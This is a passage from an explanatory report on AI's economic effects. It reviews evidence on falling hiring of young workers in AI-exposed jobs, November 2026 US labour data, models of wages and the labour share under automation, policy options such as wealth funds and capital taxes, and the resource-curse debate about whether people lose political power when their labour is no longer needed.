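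The group is also small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in its sample in November 2022. A little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations, so an 11% fall in their employment amounts to roughly half a percent of all the jobs in the sample. Employment at the firms studied rose by about 6% over the whole period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list six findings, the first of which is that there has been no widespread job displacement across the economy.

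The number of young software developers and customer service representatives fell noticeably, while the number over about thirty grew. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, the youngest group grew fastest. Employment trends differed little by age among stock clerks.

Firms reduced the number of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. People have left jobs at a lower rate since 2022, and among young workers the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young programmers to make room for AI, the rate should have fallen less in the most exposed occupations. Base pay grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs, although the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in highly paid work.

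The strongest clue that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Employment of the youngest workers has fallen in jobs where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but it has not followed the same pattern in jobs where people mostly work with Claude on tasks. Among workers over forty, employment has grown slightly faster in jobs with more of this shared use. Employment trends for young workers in exposed jobs were also worst in the states where people use Claude most.

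Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at the kind of written knowledge students get from textbooks, which is mainly what beginners have to offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned on the job, such as which customer will complain and what to do about it. This explanation fits the age pattern, but others would too. For example, firms that are unsure about the future often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

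### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. They tried to rule out other causes by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows the change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Relative change | Could it be chance? |
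|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | Very unlikely |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | Very unlikely |
| Remote work | −15 points | Very unlikely |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | Possibly |
| All three together | −8 points | Yes |

Of the three controls, education changes the estimate most, halving it. With all three, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The smaller estimate is better if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, or if demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. There is some support for the larger estimate, because the gap also appears in occupations where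 few workers have degrees, and there it affects people up to the age of 30.

The trend also began before ChatGPT. Occupations exposed to AI did much better than others during the pandemic because people could do them from home, and then they started to lose that lead. The most exposed jobs fell by about 30 points relative to the least exposed from the peak in mid-2020. The economists calculate that the first 13 points only returned these jobs to their 2018 and 2019 level, around November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 points came afterwards, so something other than a return to normal must have kept the decline going.

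The gap is also much smaller in national data. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The results match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small ones.

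Frank and colleagues make the most direct case that something other than AI started the decline. They used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to be claiming than others, but that gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, their risk levelled off instead of rising faster.

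The timing fits interest rates, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising in March 2022. In Frank and colleagues' model, ChatGPT's launch seemed to have a large effect on exposed workers until they included interest rates. Exposure after the launch then explained almost nothing more. But high interest rates and the spread of AI arrived within months of each other, so a few years of data can't separate their effects very well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' test for interest rates relies on how occupations reacted to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office workers in 2022.

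Unemployment insurance records also miss the people at the centre of the dispute, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap also appeared before ChatGPT was released. The LinkedIn data stop at the end of 2024, so they cannot be used to explain why the gap in the ADP data kept growing in 2025 and 2026.

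The two sets of findings may conflict less than their titles suggest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the economists' broadest controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. On that reading, interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the decline, and AI helped continue it.

Remote work may also help explain the fall in junior hiring. Beginners may be harder to train when their colleagues are at home, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with the ADP records, and the link remained. They think the results differ because Lambert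 and Schindler used different data, drawn from online profiles and job advertisements. They also found the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Several studies find no harm. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. This conflicts with the ADP findings less than it seems to, because unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop.

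Evidence from Denmark is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is already hurting workers. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have studied chatbot use there with surveys and official records. According to Frank and colleagues' summary of the newest Danish data, nearly everyone uses chatbots in workplaces that support it, yet there is no measurable effect on earnings. If AI quickly made workers less valuable, the effect would probably appear in their pay. But comparing the pay of people who use chatbots with that of people who don't would miss anyone employers decided not to hire.

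Results from elsewhere are mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a decline in young people's employment in Swedish jobs exposed to AI. They also cite a German study in which the link was too weak to distinguish from chance after adjusting for remote work and the recession. In data from 110 economies, job advertisements fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

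AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some American occupations since about 2024. The effect is probably well below 19%, because the estimate shrinks considerably with education and the effect appears only weakly in national surveys. It is still worth taking seriously, because the gap has kept growing since the pandemic boom unwound and interest rates peaked.

### Why losses may show up before new jobs

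Even real job losses at existing companies may make the outlook for work seem worse than it is if new companies take longer to hire. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, give an example. An established software firm can use AI to answer customer queries as soon as the answers are good enough, and it then needs fewer support staff. Someone starting a software business can also use AI to write a program in a few weeks, but still has to find out whether anyone wants it, make it reliable and win customers before hiring anybody. The lost support jobs show up in payroll statistics almost at once, while the new company's jobs may take years to appear.

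Official statistics are also slow to include new firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds new businesses to its monthly survey only twice a year, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026). In the meantime, it estimates their jobs with a model based on past patterns. Those estimates could become less accurate if AI changed how many firms people start or how many workers those firms need.

Esposito and Zhang find a similar sequence in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of about a million a year. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs. Some of this would have happened without computers, because a new firm cannot lose jobs in its first year, so new firms always add to the total, and after twenty years many workers would be at newer companies anyway.

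A better test is whether industries that automated more followed the pattern more strongly. By 1982, existing firms in those industries had clearly fallen behind, which is good evidence that losses came early in the computing era. New firms seemed to make up some of the difference by 1998, but the estimates were so uncertain that this might have been chance.

Esposito and Zhang also built a model of the economy in which AI reduces the labour needed for existing products and makes new products easier to start. In the model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. The recovery depends partly on new products needing paid workers to develop and run them. Amodei argues that AI may do that work too, and the model cannot rule this out.

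So far neither half of the sequence is visible in American job records. Up to the first quarter of 2026, jobs were no more likely to disappear or appear in industries that were more exposed to language models. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts this result, but they admit that we would see the same thing if AI had no effect. The only early sign of new work is in business applications and registrations. Other researchers found that these were 10 to 20% higher in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting a company, though many new businesses never employ anyone except their founder.

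### American jobs in November 2026

The national job figures look mostly healthy. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. In the last week of the month, 181,000 people filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The Thanksgiving holiday lowered that number a little, but claims had been falling all year.

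Employers cut 6,000 jobs over the month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change significant only if it exceeds about 122,000, so employment was effectively unchanged. Over the year employers had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month, far fewer than in 2023 and 2024. But some economists think the country may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because many people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving.

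The US labour force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by 178,000 in November. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) puts the fall over twelve months at about 1.04 million. A shrinking labour force can hide job losses, because people who stop looking no longer count as unemployed. If AI were driving people to give up looking, the number who want a job but think there is none for them should be rising. That number fell by 120,000 in November to 328,000, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Retirement and tighter immigration are more likely explanations, although the official figures do not show why people left. Part of the twelve-month fall may also come from the government's January update to its population estimates, rather than from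 people leaving the labour force.

Pay is weaker than employment. Hourly wages rose by 3% in a year, the smallest increase in almost six years. Consumer prices were rising at 3.8% in October, according to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026), so the average hour's pay probably bought less than it had a year earlier. This could be an early sign that workers are losing bargaining power. But higher petrol prices also reduce what wages can buy, and AI didn't cause them. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes them to the war in Iran.

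Finding a new job has become hard. About 1.9 million people, or 28% of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Infokava, citing the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. The share can rise even if long-term unemployment doesn't, because it also rises when fewer people become unemployed, and the number who had been out of work for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year. Both facts fit a labour market in which firms dismiss few people and hire few, which is bad for people looking for work, whatever the cause.

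Graduates should be among the first to suffer if AI damages office work in general, but their unemployment rate in October was 2.6%, against 3.8% for people who had finished high school but not gone to college. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year. AI is also creating manual work in the short run, because companies are building so many data centres. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both cut jobs the year before.

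### The view that layoffs are only delayed

Economists at Goldman Sachs accept that the wave of layoffs many people feared in 2026 did not come, but they expect AI to displace more workers later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that they expect employers to keep hiring and dismissing few people for about another year before the effects grow. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people at today's level of employment.

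They argue that firms automate in bad times. When business is good, a manager may put off reorganising a department because it is difficult and unpleasant. In a recession she has to cut costs anyway, and when sales recover she finds she can manage with fewer people. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not climb back.

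This is a good reason not to take much comfort from low layoffs in a growing economy. It also makes the forecast hard to test, because the bank does not predict a recession in 2027. Displaced workers are also not necessarily out of work permanently. Most clerks who lost their jobs in 2001 could look for work with other employers who still wanted people.

Some sceptics think mass job losses may never come. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares work to a sandwich whose filling, the core task, is shrinking while the bread, supervising and checking, is growing. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons other than output, such as having someone to share the blame. Both are probably right about large organisations in ordinary times, but neither explains why a new competitor with hardly any staff could not take those organisations' customers.

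A few signs suggest that companies have become more willing to cut jobs and name AI as the reason. Announced job cuts rose by 71% between October and November, though they remained well below the 2025 level. Marketplace reports that the companies that at least hinted at AI included the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate, whereas most earlier cases had been in technology. Companies' explanations are weak evidence, because an executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors that the firm is adopting AI than admit a mistake. Frank and colleagues, among others, call this "AI washing".

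### Which predictions the figures count against

These figures count most clearly against claims that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. They also make it unlikely that each new AI ability leads to layoffs within a year or two, since the models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026 while layoffs stayed low.

They cast some doubt on the Senate staff's figure of 97 million displaced workers by 2035, but do not refute it. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about 800,000 people a month. American employers now lay off about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons, so the increase would be hard to miss. But the staff did not say the losses would come evenly, and only one of the ten years has passed.

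Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs has more support, because the decline in the ADP records is in the hiring of beginners. But that decline is 11%, far less than the half he forecast. In May 2025 he also said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. It has not moved toward that range in the eighteen months since then, though the period he gave runs until 2030.

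The data are of little use for testing the more extreme version of his argument, in which employment holds up until machines can do nearly everything and then falls steeply. If he is right, the figures shortly before the fall would look much like those of November 2026. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence against him, but it doesn't support him either, because it would also be expected if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

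Current payroll data can't test predictions with distant dates, such as Musk's that work will be optional in less than 20 years or Hunter-Torricke's that the world will be divided by mid-century. It also can't test Hinton's claim that owners will take the gains, because that depends on how national income is split between profits and wages, not on how many people have jobs. And it can't show what people would earn if machines did almost all work, because no country has yet reached that point.

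## If machines did almost all work, what would people live on?

No economy has reached that point, so economists study it with models. Most start from the task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, in which production consists of many tasks and firms give each one to a person or a machine, whichever costs less.

Suppose a bank installs cash machines. They take over part of its tellers' work, which reduces the demand for tellers. But branches now cost less to run, so the bank may open more of them, or charge customers less, leaving them more to spend on things that people still make. New tasks may also appear, such as repairing the machines or advising customers on mortgages. Whether workers gain or lose depends on which effects are largest. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks have roughly made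 up for automated ones over long periods.

Less capable machines can hurt workers more than highly capable ones. If a company replaces a receptionist with a phone menu that costs slightly less, she loses her job and prices barely fall for everyone else. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, with the rest going to owners of capital. A standard formula for an economy with two inputs, machines (K) and workers (L), shows that wages can rise while this share falls:

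Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, a sets how much machines matter relative to workers, and ρ reflects how easily firms can swap one for the other. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 1.5, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 1.5% more machines per worker.

This example uses a = 0.4, one worker, and ρ = 1/3, which gives an elasticity of 1.5. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what a little extra labour adds to output, here 0.6 × Y^(2/3). With one machine, output is 1 and the wage is 0.60, so the labour share is 60%. With ten machines, output is about 3.12 and the wage is about 1.28. The worker earns more than twice as much, but her share falls to about 41% because the machine owners' income more than quadruples.

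An elasticity of 1.5 is high. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites studies that put it between 0.5 and 1.5, and estimates it at 0.92 for the United States. At 0.92, going from one machine to ten would raise the wage to about 1.54 and the labour share to about 65%, because the machines would need people to run them, which would make people scarcer and more valuable.

Autor and Kausik also estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. The exact figure deserves little weight, because their formula gives a different answer if capital is counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Their general point, that a smaller share of a bigger output can be worth more, doesn't depend on that figure, but it does require competition. If the share falls because firms have gained the power to overcharge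 customers or underpay staff, workers earn less.

### When a machine can replace the whole worker

In the example so far, the worker is needed however many machines there are. Now suppose engineers find a way for four machines together to do everything she does. With ten machines in the economy, four rent for 0.74 while she earns 1.28, so employers start using machines in her place. This lowers her wage and raises the rent on machines until a worker and four machines cost the same, about 0.94. Output rises slightly, from 3.12 to 3.30, but she earns less.

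After that, extra machines no longer help her, because each one is also a quarter of a rival worker.

| Machines per worker | Wage if people are still needed | Labour share | Wage if four machines can replace a worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 41% | 0.94 | 29% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 24% | 0.94 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 12.70 | 13% | 0.94 | 0.4% |

With one machine per worker, nothing changes, because people still cost less than the machines needed to replace them. But if engineers improved the machines until one could replace a worker, her wage would fall to about 0.52, less than she earned at the start, because a wage cannot stay above the cost of the machinery or computing that does the same work.

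In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works this out for an economy with many kinds of work and skill. He assumes that AGI can do any useful task given enough computing power, including physical tasks through robots, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, moving goods, scientific research and national defence. Supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts, literature and the work of judges.

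In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, including the work that some people argue humans would still specialise in because they do it relatively best. If only humans produced electricity, for example, its supply would stay fixed while the supply of everything else grew with computing, and the shortage would soon make it worth using computers to produce electricity too.

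Some people would keep working alongside the machines and earn the value of the computing their work saves. Others would keep supplementary jobs that nobody had bothered to automate, but these would pay even less relative to the cost of automating them. Restaurants would replace a human waiter who cost more than the computing needed to do his job.

As computing grows, the labour share in Restrepo's model falls towards zero. This could take a long time. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. Even on the lower figure for the brain, eight billion people would have about 80,000 times as much processing power as those computers. For the labour share to get close to zero, either computing has to grow enormously or AI has to do people's jobs with far less computing than a brain uses.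 The second is quite possible, since software can prepare a tax return without simulating everything an accountant's brain does.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before computers could do any work. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. But his baseline is an economy with no computing at all, and he assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the worked example, a worker with no machines makes about 0.22, so her wage could fall from 1.28 to 0.52 and still be above that level. A zone without AI would also have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, though Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both.

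Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would necessarily gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated. They point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of people's jobs. They also question whether workers would be paid what they add to output if the owners of AI had gained overwhelming political power. This second doubt weakens Restrepo's result considerably, because the zone without AI protects workers only if they are allowed to set it up.

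If a shortage of computing holds automation back, Restrepo expects total wages to rise steadily, though pay for particular skills would fall temporarily. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, workers may suddenly lose much of their pay when a system learns the last task that only they could do.

### Who gets the income now

American businesses outside farming paid 53.0% of their output to workers in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly compensation, including benefits, still rose by 1% after inflation over the year, so workers received a smaller share of a larger output.

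AI probably doesn't explain much of the decline. On a somewhat different measure that Autor and Kausik use, the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) lists weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas among the causes. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, and it should be growing unusually fast if AI were transforming production.

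If labour's share of income fell to zero, people could still live on income from capital, provided everyone owned plenty of it. But the poorer half of American households held only 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve data in FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). CBS News reported that the richest 1% held 31.7% of all US household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since records began in 1989 and about as much as the bottom 90% held combined.

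Automation may also add little to the value of most people's main asset. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. They expect an ordinary house in Kansas City to gain little, because it plays no part in making robots or running data centres.

### Would the richest end up owning nearly everything?

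Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and wages rose. But robots that could work without people would stay useful however many there were, so accumulating them would no longer lower returns and raise wages in this way.

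If wages then became a negligible part of income, income would be about as unequal as ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and at well over 0.9 for ownership of public companies. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

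They expect the gap to keep widening. Families that saved most would pull ahead, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. The rich would also have access to better investments. Private firms, which ordinary savers can rarely buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Poor countries would suffer too. They have been catching up by giving underused workers modern equipment, which wouldn't help if the equipment no longer needed workers.

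In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but thinks a 100% share is a very special case. It requires either that people have no relative advantage at anything or that capital grows forever. For capital to grow forever, each new machine has to earn enough to cover its loss of value and still reward the saver for waiting, no matter how many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder, because a chip loses value quickly when a better one will soon be available.

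Whether the labour share of income falls to zero can depend on how quickly machines lose value. Suppose that a machine costs 1 to build, savers want a return of 4% a year, and four machines can replace a worker. The rent on a machine then never falls below about 0.24 a year. If machines lose 10% of their value each year, investors need only 0.14 a year, so they keep building forever and the labour share goes to zero. If machines lose 30%, investors need 0.34 and stop at about one and a half machines per worker, with a labour share of 57%. In that case, robots that could replace people would exist but wouldn't be worth building in large numbers. Machines that could build other machines more cheaply would change that, and Trammell and Patel expect such machines.

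People might also keep paying for human work because they prefer that a human do it. Ben Thompson is hopeful about this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, though he allows that it might be wishful thinking. Imas's example of coffee shops employing more baristas relies on the same preference. In a follow-up, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives the idea more weight than it gets in most economic models. Someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food would probably rather have one concert ticket than a second full warehouse. If everybody felt that way, nearly all spending could eventually go to human performers, even if people liked concerts only a little.

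Trammell doubts that most people could live on wages from work that customers prefer humans to do. Beaches and other scarce things would also hold their value, and governments and companies would keep spending on whatever helps them beat each other, such as weapons and lawyers. People also have limited time, and going to a concert would mean missing far better machine-made entertainment. He compares a human-driven taxi to a slow, bumpy horse that most people would not ride even if it were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of US output, and wages in those industries equal less than 0.6% of output. Performers' earnings would have to grow enormously to replace everyone else's wages, and a few stars might take most of the money.

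In *Dos Capital*, Zvi objects to a more basic, unstated assumption that the world will keep supporting humanity. Trammell and Patel's rich families would stay rich only if someone kept enforcing their property rights, which would be far from certain if AI systems did all the work and controlled the weapons. Even if the assumption holds, their conclusion is no more comforting for people who own nothing.

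### Could businesses run out of customers?

A common reply is that companies cannot do without workers for long, because workers are also their customers. Chen builds on this idea in a model of a crisis in which each firm saves money by replacing staff with AI, but the dismissed staff spend less, so other firms' sales fall and those firms automate to cut their own costs. The highest-earning fifth of Americans account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that is exposed to AI.

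Suppose workers spend 70 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners of capital spend 30. Moving a tenth of national income from wages to profits would then cut consumer spending by 4% of national income. If nothing made up for that drop, it would be roughly the scale of a bad recession.

In Chen's model, the labour share holds steady if new tasks for people appear quickly enough, and otherwise may settle at a lower level. The spiral runs out of control only if AI improves faster than a certain threshold. Chen calls the exercise "a stress test, not a forecast". Slow adoption by firms, or government payments to people who lose their income, would also weaken the spiral.

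Economists usually reply that money not paid in wages becomes somebody else's income. Owners can spend or invest it, and building a data centre creates demand just as building a kitchen does. If they save it and nobody wants to borrow it, the central bank can cut interest rates and the government can send out cheques. These remedies can come too late for people with mortgages, so a severe slump is possible. But weak demand would be unlikely to last for decades if robots were highly profitable, because investors would be spending heavily to build more of them.

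Companies might not always need most people to be prosperous customers. An economy could run at full capacity with most people buying almost nothing, because owners could buy from each other and firms could sell chips, power and machinery to other firms.

### What could replace wages

Raising enough money would probably be the easy part. In the example with ten machines per worker, the worker loses 0.34 when machines that can replace her arrive, while the owners' income rises from 1.84 to 2.36. A tax of about 15% on the owners' income would make up her loss and still leave them better off than before. With a hundred machines per worker, a tax of less than 2% would cover the same payment.

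The money would not restore workers' bargaining power. An employer who pays badly may lose staff, and a strike stops production. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but adds, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." People who live on a payment could not put pressure on whoever provides it by refusing to work.

**Cash payments**, such as a universal income, are the simplest replacement for wages. They would let people refuse bad jobs, and those who received enough to save could gradually build up property. But the government would set the amount and the conditions. It could cut the payments, or stop them for people who moved abroad or took part in protests, without losing any output. Recipients would have only legal and political defences. Whether governments would keep paying people whose work they didn't need is a separate question.

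**Public wealth funds** would give people a claim on the profits instead of a payment that depends on the annual budget. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Such a fund could grow with the AI economy, whereas a fixed payment would fall further behind. It might also own enough shares to influence how companies behave, but the fund's managers and the politicians who appoint them would hold that influence. Citizens could not sell their part of the fund, borrow against it or move it somewhere safer.

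She could do those things if the state gave her shares of her own. Trammell and Patel favour spreading capital itself for this reason, since they see little point in private property in an automated economy if only a few people have any. But a person who sold her shares in a bad year would have no wage to buy them back with, so Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend what they own, which would protect her income but give her less control over her shares.

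**Capital taxes** could pay for either cash or shares. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, with higher rates on large inheritances. About half of what people leave is money they saved for their own old age and didn't live to spend, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. A tax on land and minerals would be harder to escape, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

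Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers, and he is right that it can as long as firms need people. If a tax reduced the number of machines in the example from ten to eight, the wage would fall from 1.28 to about 1.18. But once four machines can replace a worker, her wage stays at 0.94 after the same loss of machines. So a tax that would be a mistake today could be sensible later, and a government would have to judge when that point had come.

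By then the owners might be hard to tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax rate. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and within a year if it earns 100%. Robot factories that need no local workforce could go almost anywhere, and countries that wanted them would compete to offer low taxes. Owners could threaten to leave, which would give them leverage over governments similar to what workers have when they can strike. A worldwide tax would remove that threat, but it would need the agreement of the countries that stood to gain from undercutting it.

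## Do people lose political power when their labour is no longer needed?

Taxes could replace lost wages, but only if governments chose to collect them and pay the money out. Many people who predict disempowerment doubt that they would. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers grant rights and services partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI does the work, its owners pay the taxes, and machines do the fighting.
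3. Rulers stop needing most people, who can no longer apply pressure by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to serve.
4. Rulers withdraw the rights and services, or let them lose their meaning.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give the fullest version of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They named it after the resource curse, the disputed finding that states rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse government or slower growth. They argue that income from AI will remove the reasons governments and companies now have for investing in ordinary people.

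Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening to revolt. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $400,000. If it taxes earnings at 30%, it gets back $120,000, which is more than it spent. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $50,000, the government gets back only $15,000 and needs some other reason to spend the remaining $85,000.

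A government might well have a reason to keep spending on people whose labour it doesn't need. Governments already pay for hospices, and nobody expects dying patients to repay the cost in taxes. In a democracy, parents can also vote for spending on their children. So people would lose political power only if AI weakened their votes as well as their earnings. Drago and Laine think it would, because citizens can remove their leaders only while leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". But a government that loses an election usually leaves because officials, judges and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed, whether or not any voter threatened to strike. If so, replacing soldiers and officials with AI would endanger democracy more than replacing accountants would.

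Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that this preference won't help if nobody has a reason to fund schools. They suggest that the curse would be taking hold if states came to depend on taxing AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides 75% of its revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Drago and Laine also give the example of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and is one of the world's strongest democracies, so this warning sign would need to be considered alongside how a country is governed.

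### Does oil make governments less democratic?

A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource such as oil, rather than from taxes on its people's work. It is the nearest thing in modern history to a government that doesn't need its people. Political scientists have suggested several ways oil money could protect such a government. The government could keep taxes low, so that people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It could also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for more police and soldiers.

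In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether fuel exports predicted a lower score five years later, allowing for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and OECD membership. Each percentage point of national output that came from fuel exports lowered the score by about 0.035, so a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait lost roughly a point and a half.

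Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Exports of food and other crops did not reduce democracy either. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits mostly go to private sellers, not the government.

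But Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and no list of controls can cover them all. One solution is to follow each country over time and see whether it becomes less democratic as its own oil income grows. Ross tried a version of this and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) relied mainly on this kind of comparison, using records going back to 1800. They found no resource curse and, if anything, higher oil income went with more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and found the pattern the curse predicts in only eight.

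Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 countries without it did so more than twice as often.

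Andersen and Ross also criticised the country-by-country check. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil improved much more. An oil state's progress therefore doesn't show that oil did no harm, because the state might have progressed further without it.

They are more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years when they assumed that oil's influence changed in 1980, but by 4.7 points when they assumed it changed in 1984. They also admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

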